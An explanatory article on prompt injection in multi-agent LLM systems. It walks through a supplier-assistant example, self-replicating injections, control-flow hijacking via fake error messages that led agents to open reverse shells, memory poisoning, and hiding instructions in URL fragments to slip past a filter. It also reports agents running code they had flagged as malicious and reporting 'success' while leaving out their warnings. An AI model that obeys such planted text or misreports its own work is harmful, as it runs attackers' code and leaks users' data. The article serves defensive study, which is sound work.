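# Prompt injection in multi-agent LLM systems and how many sub-agents to permit

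## How agents delegate work, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM). The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give orders. If the model can only write answers, the direct result is a bad answer. But many LLM products now also browse the web, open mailboxes, run programs and send messages, and some split a task among several copies of a model that report to one coordinator. The number of copies matters because each one that reads outside material gives an attacker another place to put instructions, and the coordinator may hold permissions that the copy lacks.

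### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines an agent as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function that the software offers to the model, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends email. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes the tool's name and parameters, and the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the loop into six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves background documents if it has a store of them, reasons about what to do, generates a tool call, executes the call, and adds the result to its memory.

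That memory is the agent's context, meaning all the text the model reads when it produces the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says the context includes the system prompt (the agent developer's standing instructions), tool descriptions, external data and the message history. After a few dozen tool calls, most of the context can easily be text that neither the agent's developer nor the user wrote.

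Anthropic also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the steps. A hostile document in a workflow can corrupt the output of the step that reads it. In an agent, it can also change which step comes next, because the model chooses each tool call based on what is in its context.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

For example, an employee might ask a company's assistant which of six suppliers offers the best terms for a component. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents and acts on their reports, divides the job among five sub-agents. A web reader visits the suppliers' sites, a mailbox reader searches the purchasing team's inbox for quotations, a database agent looks up past orders and contract prices, a code runner calculates total costs, and a messenger emails suppliers and colleagues. Each sub-agent is a separate model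 instance with its own context and tools.

An orchestrator starts a sub-agent through a tool call, like any other, as Willison points out in *Subagents*. The orchestrator writes a brief, a fresh model instance starts with that brief and runs its own loop, and its answer comes back as the result of the call. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, the parent agent passes down only the brief and receives only the sub-agent's final message. The pages and files the sub-agent reads, and its failed searches, stay in its own context. However, a "fork" starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, and a sub-agent with a messaging tool can write to other agents by name. A sub-agent can also start its own sub-agents, unless the developer's settings prevent it.

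Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how delegation works in a real product. The lead agent analyses the user's question, saves a plan and starts several sub-agents in parallel. Each sub-agent searches, judges its results, refines its queries and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more sub-agents. Each sub-agent's brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. In early versions, the lead agent gave vague briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

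Designers accept the trouble of delegation mainly to keep the main agent's context short. Anthropic's engineers report that a model recalls information less accurately as its context grows, an effect known as context rot. They attribute this partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so doubling the context quadruples the number of pairwise relationships. A sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, likewise says that exploration notes and test logs bury the requirements and decisions that the main conversation should hold.

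Parallel work also saves time. In Anthropic's research system, running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Sub-agents can also have specialised instructions. For example, the database agent's prompt can include detailed query rules that would clutter the orchestrator's prompt. The developer can also restrict each sub-agent's tools. The web reader doesn't need an email tool, and if the developer leaves that tool off its list, the web reader can't use it. In Anthropic's SDK, however, a sub-agent without a tool list gets every tool available to sub-agents.

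It is harder to say how much delegation improves results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. In the same post, it said that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from using more tokens, not from delegation itself. Anthropic also advised against multi-agent systems for tasks where agents must share one context or depend heavily on each other, and considered most coding tasks a poor fit. Coding products have still adopted sub-agents, and *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison, 2026) lists seven that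 support them.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's, perhaps to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while carrying out someone else's request, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with the system directly.

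Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that researchers had previously assumed the person attacking the model was the one prompting it. They showed that invisible text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They classified attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can publish it for a search to retrieve, email it to a mailbox that a model processes, or trick a user into pasting it into the chat. The attacker can also hide it in an image, or use a smaller first instruction that tells the model to fetch the rest. They anticipated attacks on assistants that read and send email and access personal data, which is close to what the supplier assistant does.

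Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have created. Text that the user pastes in is untrusted if someone else could have written it. A supplier's website is untrusted, and so is every message in the purchasing inbox, including those from honest firms, because anyone can write to that address.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, someone other than the user or the AI, which excludes the direct form. Wang and colleagues include both the direct and indirect forms, and add a supply-chain form in which the attacker corrupts training data or a document store. Of the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with the indirect form and 17 with the direct.

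Planted instructions can look like ordinary messages rather than commands. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. A message to the purchasing team might present a harmful request as a routine step in a process the reader already follows. Such a message contains little that a filter for suspicious phrases could detect. To catch it, the filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

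### One stream of text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers have largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send instructions and data separately so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this remedy does not work for LLMs. An LLM receives everything as one sequence and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

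The argument alone proves a little less than it seems to, because developers do mark the text. They wrap each part of the context in tags that assign it a role (system, user, tool result and so on), and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. A next-token predictor could in principle learn to respect the tags perfectly, so whether real models do has to be measured.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. The test uses an instruction s, some data d and a short probe string x that itself contains a request. The model receives x once as part of the instruction, (s + x, d), and once as part of the data, (s, x + d). A model that separates instructions from data should normally respond quite differently to the two inputs. If the outputs look alike, the model has treated the data as an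 instruction, and its separation score is low.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag around a token from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the same text a 2% probability of being user text, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

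Text written in a user's style but placed under a tool tag, which is the relevant case for an agent reading a web page, gave a similar result. In one model, the probe rated such text 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. These probes need access to a model's internal states, so the finding does not automatically extend to closed commercial models, but it gives David C's argument empirical support that the appeal to next-token prediction lacks.

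Training still helps. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Ye and colleagues write that a model may refuse because it registers that the text came from a tool, which would also protect it against new attacks, or because it recognises a familiar pattern of attack, which would not. They think current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar patterns. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible replacements, including typed regions of the context and external programs that decide which content may authorise an action. It describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

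A trust boundary is the line between parts of a system with different levels of authority, and security engineers place checks where anything crosses it. Inside a single context, the tags mark a trust boundary but cannot enforce it. A designer who wants an enforceable boundary has to put it elsewhere, such as between two agents or between an agent and a tool. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can get material into the system. For the supplier assistant, it includes every site the web reader may open and every message the mailbox reader may retrieve.

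### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually express the danger as an attack success rate, which can refer to either of two quantities. One is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches his goal. The other is the share of attacked scenarios in which he reaches it at least once within the number of attempts the test allows. The two can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a rate of 2% per attempt becomes 87% over 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but a success rate is hard to interpret unless you know which quantity it refers to.

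How well a defence works also depends on whether the attacker responds to it. Testing a system against a fixed set of old attacks measures only how well it handles those attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the specific defence and revises his text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues cite success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Email and web pages make adaptive attacks easier because the attacker can try again with almost no effort or money.

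### The supplier assistant, agent by agent

The five sub-agents differ in what they read, what they hold and what they can do. In this example, staff enter all the database records, the mailbox reader cannot send mail, and the code runner has a network connection to download software.

| Agent | Reads untrusted content | Holds private data | Can act outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Only through reports | Only through reports | Only through sub-agents |
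| Web reader | Yes | No | Only by requesting pages |
| Mailbox reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Database agent | No | Yes | No |
| Code runner | Only in files it receives | Only in files it receives | Yes, over the network |
| Messenger | No | Only in its brief | Yes, by email |

OpenAI analyses such systems in terms of sources, which are ways to influence the system, and sinks, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. The web reader and the mailbox reader are sources. The messenger and the code runner are sinks. The web reader can also be a sink, because the address of a page it requests can carry information to the page's owner. An attacker who emails the purchasing team to steal a rival's contract prices reaches only the mailbox reader, which cannot read the database or send anything. To get the prices out, he needs the mailbox reader's report to influence the orchestrator,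 which can call both the database agent and the messenger.

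## How an injection passes from a sub-agent to the orchestrator

To use the orchestrator's permissions, an attacker has to get something into a sub-agent's report that changes what the orchestrator does next. Researchers have described at least three attacks on multi-agent systems that people often call prompt injection. They work differently, so a defence that stops one may do nothing against another.

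### Three attacks from the same web page

Suppose one of the six suppliers is dishonest and controls a page that the web reader will open. He could place an ordinary indirect injection there, instructing the web reader to drop its task and report that his firm is the cheapest. If the web reader obeys, the employee may choose the wrong supplier. But the orchestrator has received only a false price. The attacker has redirected one agent and can do only what that agent's tools and answers allow.

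The attacker could also write an instruction that copies itself. The text tells the web reader to do something harmful and to repeat the whole text in its report. The report puts the instruction in the orchestrator's context, and if the orchestrator obeys too, it copies the text into the briefs it writes for other sub-agents. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared this to a computer virus and found multi-agent systems highly susceptible even when the agents did not share all their messages with one another. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) summarises that paper's result as a success rate above 80% with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for harms that included stealing data and writing malware.

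Each compromised agent relays the injected text through its normal reports, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, so the attacker does not need access to the messages between agents. The survey cites an experiment in which one image shown to one agent went on to compromise more than a million others.

Self-replication is still difficult because each agent on the route must both obey the instruction and copy it. A web reader that ignores the instruction and summarises the page in its own words breaks the chain. Copying also leaves repeated text in the messages. Triedman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi spread self-replicating text through the email assistants of a simulated company. The experimenters also built a filter that compares each new email with the earlier ones in the chain and looks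 for repetition.

In control-flow hijacking, the attacker corrupts the reports that agents exchange, and so changes which agent the system calls next and for what. In its pure form, the attack doesn't require the sub-agent to obey or copy an injected instruction. For example, the dishonest supplier makes his page look like an error message. The web reader accurately reports the error, and the orchestrator looks for a workaround, but the only one the page offers carries out the attack.

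### Data and coordination metadata

Triedman and colleagues explain the attack by dividing what agents send each other into data and metadata. Data is the content an agent was asked for, such as the price of a component. Metadata is the operational information the system uses to decide what to do next, such as status reports, progress updates ("five of six suppliers done") and error messages ("the sixth site refused access").

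Conventional programs usually keep the data an operation returns separate from the report of whether it succeeded. When a program asks the operating system to open a file, a separate status code reports success or failure, and nothing written in the file can change that code. In an LLM system, both reach the orchestrator as text, often in the same message. If a tool opens a file that contains the words of an error message, the orchestrator can therefore wrongly conclude that the file failed to open.

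Suppose the supplier assistant's orchestrator asks the web reader for the sixth supplier's price list. The page loads, but its text falsely claims that the list is protected and that visitors must download and run a small program to view it. The web reader reports that it could not get the prices and passes on the site's explanation. The orchestrator has only five of the six prices it needs and a sub-agent that can run programs, so it tells the code runner to download the program and run it. The code runner uses its network connection to do so, and the supplier's program is now running inside the company's system, alongside any order files the code runner has received.

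No agent abandoned its task. The employee wanted six prices, and every step was an attempt to get the sixth. A check for whether each agent was still working on its assignment would find nothing wrong. Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents confused deputies, a computer security term for programs tricked into using their legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The web reader passed a stranger's request to the orchestrator as a status report from a fellow agent.

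The last step depends on the code runner accepting a request because another agent made it. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested that step on its own and found that every model in the experiment ran a malicious command when a peer agent asked for it. The invoked agent had a terminal tool and ran the command without an injection or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training).

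Triedman and colleagues also define an attack formally. They model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents A₁ to Aₙ as the nodes and the connections between them as the edges. A run produces an action trace, a list of the actions each agent took, in which each step depends on the output of the one before. An attack is an input d′ such that, once an agent has processed it, the rest of the trace follows a sequence the attacker chose. This definition applies whether or not any agent recognised d′ as an instruction or produced harmful output itself.

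Labeling messages with their source is a natural defense against self-replicating text. Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM Tagging, which marks a message as coming from another agent, and reported that it significantly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. Labels should help less against a false error. The web reader did write the report, so the label would be accurate, but the orchestrator would still lack the price and have a suggested way to get it.

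### How Triedman and colleagues tested the attack

The Cornell Tech team chose three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent assistants: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three control schemes. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator picks the next agent and keeps a ledger of the task. Selector is similar but has no ledger, and in Round-Robin the agents take turns in a fixed order. The team left the frameworks close to their default settings and used four models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran CrewAI only with the OpenAI models because the Gemini models did not work in it.

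In most runs the attacker's goal was a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. The attack had two main versions. In the local version, the user asked what was in a file, and the file imitated a permission error. In the web version, the user asked about a page, and a false error on the page led the agents to download a second file and run it. The team wrote three styles of error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, so a typical cell in the table below covers about 60 runs. They altered the agent that executes code so that, at the final step, it wrote a marker to a file instead of running the attacker's program. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent wrote the marker.

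They also ran three kinds of baseline. The systems succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, when asked to read a harmless file or page. When the user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never opened one, while GPT-4o mini refused in 86% and opened one in 6%. The two Gemini models never refused, and complied in 37% and 41% of runs. The third baseline used ordinary indirect injections taken from three earlier templates, which succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs in every configuration measured. They did not measure Selector for this baseline.

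The false errors succeeded far more often. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent for the web version, then for the local file.

| Framework and control scheme | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 / 97 | 88 / 35 | 88 / 97 | 33 / 3 | 67 / 58 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 / 95 | 98 / 70 | 78 / 70 | 38 / 20 | 70 / 64 |
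| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73 / 87 | 100 / 68 | 73 / 77 | 60 / 0 | 77 / 58 |
| CrewAI, default | 62 / 68 | 43 / 48 | – | – | 53 / 58 |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90 / 8 | 88 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 49 / 2 |

The last column differs from the averages that Triedman and colleagues published. Their September 2025 version gives AutoGen's web averages as 58%, 64% and 58%, and its local averages as 67%, 70% and 77%. They appear to have swapped the two sets. They also give 45% for MetaGPT on the web, where the cells average 48.5%. Their headline range for malicious web pages, 45–64%, is therefore too low, and the cells give roughly 49–77%.

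The GPT-4o results are the most informative because the model never opened a reverse shell when the user asked for one, yet systems built on it ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the web runs. The Gemini results are less informative, since those models would often open a reverse shell on request.

The Round-Robin row is evidence against the idea that the attack works by deceiving an orchestrator about which agent to call. Round-Robin calls agents in a fixed order, yet the web version of the attack succeeded more often there than under either of AutoGen's other schemes. Each agent can see part of what the others have done, and the agent that runs code always gets a turn. If that agent reads the report containing the false error, the attack can succeed without changing the order of calls. Fixing the order in advance therefore gives no protection when an agent that reads the web and an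 agent that runs code share a transcript.

The attacks worked through text, images and video. In AutoGen, a single page containing both the false error and the malicious code succeeded in about 20% of runs. A screenshot of an attack page, with no extractable text, succeeded in 27% to 36%. The transcript of a video in which the researchers read the attack text aloud occasionally led a system to open a reverse shell. A filter that scans the text of web pages would miss both the screenshot and the video.

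CrewAI could also draw on stored data about the user, so the team used it to test data theft. The attack told the system to compile a personal profile, download a script and send the profile away. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack worked in 37% of local runs and 27% of web runs. When GPT-4o directed sub-agents running on GPT-4o mini, the rates were 65% and 18%. When GPT-4o mini directed sub-agents running on GPT-4o, they were 23% and 18%. Triedman and colleagues suggest that better orchestrators complete long attacks more reliably for the same reason they complete long tasks more reliably. That's plausible, but four combinations of two models are weak evidence, and the reverse-shell results on the web don't fit the pattern neatly.

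All four models are now old and the frameworks have changed, so the percentages are best treated as historical results. The gap between the baselines and the attack may still be relevant, because a developer who tested these systems with the standard injections of the time would have seen almost none succeed.

### Agents that noticed the danger

In some runs, an agent recognised the malicious code and the system ran it anyway. Triedman and colleagues describe a CrewAI run in which an agent reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It invented a dummy file, read that, and found that the contents were not what the user wanted. The task was still unfinished, and the false error still gave the only apparent way to finish it. The system then went back to the original file and executed it.

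In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent saw that the code was malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. It acted on metadata containing the word "success", even though the data contained the warnings.

In one AutoGen case, the attack used an old injection template that almost never worked. The coding agent refused and advised the user to scan the computer for malware. The agent that executes code then sent the routine message it sends whenever it has nothing to run, saying that it had found no code and needed some. The file-reading agent responded with an example of the kind of command the coding agent had warned about, marked as dangerous and not for execution. The executing agent ran it, which opened a reverse shell that no agent had set out to open.

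In one run, a user asked an AutoGen system about a harmless file, and the system answered correctly. The agents then went on to the next file in the directory, which happened to be one of the researchers' attack files, and executed it. An orchestrator that stops when the user has an answer would have avoided this.

Warnings of this kind could still be useful if something outside the agents collected them. The team tried using GPT-4o mini to classify the runs from their logs, but it missed too many successful attacks, including one in which the reverse shell had clearly executed. They searched the logs for fixed patterns and checked by hand instead.

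### How different is it from ordinary injection?

Triedman and colleagues describe control-flow hijacking as a new threat that is conceptually separate from indirect prompt injection. The security firm Trail of Bits, which built its own demonstrations of the attack, calls it a variant of prompt injection aimed at control flow. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects how much one can conclude from the experiments.

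The attack texts in the paper's appendix combine an error message with instructions to report being blocked, and they name the agents that should act and in what order. A sub-agent that passes all this on is partly following the page's instructions. The tests therefore only approximate the pure case, in which an agent truthfully reports an error and the orchestrator works out the rest. The false errors may have succeeded mainly because they were better written than the old templates, which are blunt orders for a model to ignore its instructions.

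Another benchmark, *TAMAS* (2025), gives some support to that reading. It reports that ordinary indirect injections succeeded 27.4% of the time on average in Magentic-One and 56.4% in a round-robin system, far above the near-zero rates in the Cornell experiments. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. In Magentic-One, closed models such as GPT-4o averaged 15.6% and open ones 39.2%. Part may also come from the Cornell attacks' goal of opening a reverse shell, which is one of the most recognisable kinds of malicious code. The near-zero rates are specific to the Cornell templates and goal, and cannot be generalised to all multi-agent systems.

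The Cornell baselines also do not test the same false errors on a single agent that holds both the file tool and the code tool, a comparison that would help decide how many sub-agents to allow. If such an agent was deceived just as often, the cause would be letting anything that reads outside text trigger code execution, rather than dividing the work among agents. The results do establish the narrower point that a model's refusal of a direct request does not predict what a system built on that model will do when the request arrives as the solution to a problem.

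### Design choices that open the path

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* investigates which features of a system let the attack through. It presents small working demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. These show that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is, because they come without success rates. Each demonstration depends on a decision that a developer could have made differently.

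The basic demonstration has an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web and an agent that runs code. The browsing agent can hand work directly to the code agent. When it reads a malicious page, it does this, and the code runs without the orchestrator's involvement. The same link in the supplier assistant would let the web reader brief the code runner directly. Removing that link wouldn't make the system safe, as the Cornell results show, but it would put one more decision, and a place for a check, between the page and the code. Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of its source to every input, adding to the record as the input moves between agents, and using ordinary code to block any transition the developer has not allowed.

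Memory lets an attacker split the attack across visits. In another demonstration, the browsing agent can save the user's preferences for later sessions. The first page only plants a false preference, which tells the agent to send any code it finds to the code agent without asking. When the user later asks for a summary of a different page that contains code, the agent follows the preference and sends the code on for execution. A designer who inspected only the second page would find little wrong with it. Trail of Bits proposes limiting memory to fixed values, so that a weather assistant, for example, could store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius".

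The same trick can steal data from a system whose code agent runs in an isolated container. The browsing agent stores the false preference, then opens a page of medical records and a page with an incomplete program. It fills the gaps in the program with the medical data and passes the completed program to the code agent, which sends the data out. The container protects the user's computer but not the records, which are already inside it and can leave through its network connection.

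Cycles between agents make such attacks harder to trace. Trail of Bits built a system in which the code agent can publish web pages and the browsing agent can visit them. A malicious page supplies a program that creates a second malicious page on the user's machine, and a comment in the program prompts the code agent to send the browsing agent there. The false preference then enters memory from a local page that the system itself produced. The firm notes that multi-agent systems sometimes contain such cycles unintentionally. It advises developers to avoid them or deliberately control them, because one compromise can set off a cascade of others.

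Tools can also mislead an agent. In one demonstration, the browsing agent has a tool whose name suggests that it parses search results safely. The agent uses the tool without being told to, and when the tool processes certain content, it inserts malicious instructions into the agent's output.

In another demonstration, a security model inspects whatever the browsing agent receives from the web. The attacker bypasses this check by hiding instructions in the web address, after the # sign, where browsers expect the name of a section of the page. The address comes from the user or another agent, so the model doesn't inspect it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports the same gap in a six-agent system, where injections in messages between agents never passed through the filters on outside input and succeeded 31% of the time.

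Trail of Bits concludes that security checks belong in the orchestration layer and in ordinary code, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into misreporting its own security status. The firm also advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents, since it believes each added agent usually adds uncertainty. It bases this judgement on only a handful of demonstrations, but the judgement fits how the attacks work, because most of them need a second agent that can do something the first cannot.

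### Newer models and newer defences

The closest tests on recent models change either the attack or the set-up used in the Cornell work. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested a "Telephone Loop Attack", which leads a multi-agent web system to one attacker-controlled site and then to a second that holds the main payload. It succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and 0% with Claude 4.6. Claude 4.6 visited the first site in every run, but usually recognised the suspicious pattern there and warned the user in 92% of runs. The GPT systems gave no warning even when they resisted, and when the attack succeeded the user saw only an unexplained crash. Letting the models reason for longer did not help, and made one of them worse. Claude 4.6's result is encouraging, but it covers only one recognisable attack, and the researchers had not yet tried stealthier versions.

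Old injection templates are still a poor guide to how well an agent resists attacks tailored to its task, as they were in 2025. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which did not test hijacking between agents, old templates succeeded in at most 5% of attempts against GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks tailored to tasks with legal documents succeeded 66.2% of the time against a GPT-5.2 agent and 9.5% of the time against one running Claude Opus 4.6.

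A larger study, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), tested how orchestrators respond to a corrupt sub-agent. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four sub-agents. One had a risky private goal, and the other three served the user and could contradict it. When one of them did, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average across 16 combinations of model and software, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Because the risky sub-agent was corrupt by design, the result concerns how orchestrators handle a bad report, not how an honest agent comes to write one. The situation was also uncommon. A risky sub-agent kept its authority after another had contradicted it in only 760 of 27,826 runs, partly because contradicting evidence often never arrived.

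Their experiment with labels shows that coordination metadata can change which sub-agents the orchestrator consults before any of them has reported. The orchestrator saw a description of each sub-agent, including whether it belonged to the same family of models as the orchestrator. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Verifying identities made the risky sub-agent more credible. When Mao and colleagues had one model, Minimax-M3, work with verified identities, harm at the end of the task rose in all three software environments.

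The timing of a correction also mattered. When all four sub-agents had reported and contradicting evidence was available, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came after. In the supplier example, raising a doubt about the download helps much more before the code runner receives its brief than after.

Commercial coding tools have the same weakness in some form. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with forged files that only a careful reader would detect. The attack needs no special access, only a file placed where an agent might read it. The researchers warn that testers typically miss the failure when they examine only the orchestrator, and that a strong orchestrator does not make up for a weak sub-agent. They also found that repeated measurements of the same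 case disagreed 13.0% of the time, which is a reason to treat any result based on a few dozen runs as an estimate.

Newer defences try to trace untrusted material from the page to the final action. Triedman and colleagues, with Justin Wagle, have published a follow-up paper on breaking and repairing defences against control-flow hijacking. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses the messages between agents and the record of tool calls to reconstruct the material's path, then applies fixed rules to it. The earlier defences used for comparison examine the prompt and the pending action, which in the supplier example would be a request to compare prices and a request to run a price viewer. *SafeFlow* would also examine the page. But it relies on a language model to reconstruct part of the context, and that part can vary from run to run.

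*AGATE* (2026) assesses each action by who authorised it and where its material came from. The paper tests this method on 153 recorded attack chains and identifies two problems for checks that trace content: agents rewrite the details of a request as they pass it on, and they often have good reasons to reuse outside content. An orchestrator routinely does both. It turns reports into briefs in its own words, and the supplier's download link may be the only part of the web page that reaches the code runner unchanged.

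## How delegation lets an attacker gain permissions

The dishonest supplier in the download example had no permission to run a program on the company's computers. The orchestrator had that permission and ran the program for him after reading a report from its own web reader. An attacker who reaches one agent can thus gain another agent's permissions, which computer security has called the "confused deputy" problem since 1988.

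### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

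The user had no permission to write there, and the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had the user's authority to write the user's output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it could not specify which one applied to a given file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, the term Triedman and colleagues borrowed for sub-agents.

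An orchestrator is in much the same position. It acts for the employee who requested the work, using tools the developer gave it. When a report contains a download link, the link corresponds to the file name. The supplier chooses what to run, and the orchestrator provides the permission. If the code runner checks anything, it checks that the order came from the orchestrator, so the order passes. More generally, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf it acts.

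Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but any check would either block people with good reasons to write to the directory or need an update for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for his own output file instead of a file name. He can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one.

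The supplier assistant could borrow the idea. The employee might give it references to six approved contacts, and the messenger would accept only those, not an address from a stranger's email. That would stop mail to strangers, but the orchestrator could still send one supplier's contract prices to another of the six, because what it reads partly determines how it uses its references. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted operations. An orchestrator that acts on free-text reports about web pages doesn't have that property.

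### What one compromised agent can reach

An attacker who compromises an agent gains more than that agent's own tools. The agent's reachable authority is a better measure of this gain, because it also counts the tools of every agent that will act on its messages, directly or through others. Let T(a) be the tools of agent a, and draw an arrow a → b if agent b acts on messages from a. The reachable authority R(a) is then T(a) together with T(b) for every agent b reachable from a by following arrows.

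In the supplier assistant, the orchestrator briefs every sub-agent and each one reports back to it, so the arrows connect each agent to all the others.

| Compromised agent | Can do with its own tools | Can also cause through other agents | Can an outsider write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Request pages | Mailbox searches, database queries, running programs, sending email | Yes, on any site it opens |
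| Mailbox reader | Search the inbox | Page requests, database queries, running programs, sending email | Yes, by email |
| Database agent | Query orders and contract prices | Page requests, mailbox searches, running programs, sending email | No, while staff enter every record |
| Code runner | Run programs and use the network | Page requests, mailbox searches, database queries, sending email | Only through files and programs it receives |
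| Messenger | Send email | Page requests, mailbox searches, database queries, running programs | No |
| Orchestrator | Brief the five sub-agents | Everything the sub-agents can do | Only through reports |

Each row adds up to the same list of permissions. The developer gave the mailbox reader only one tool, but in the worst case, an attacker who controls its reports can trigger any action the system can take. The agents differ mainly in how easily an outsider can reach them.

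Removing the messenger wouldn't keep the contract prices inside the company, because the code runner could still upload them and the web reader could still request a page whose address contained them. Cutting an arrow does more, because if the web reader's report went only to the employee and no agent acted on it, the web reader's reachable authority would shrink to requesting pages.

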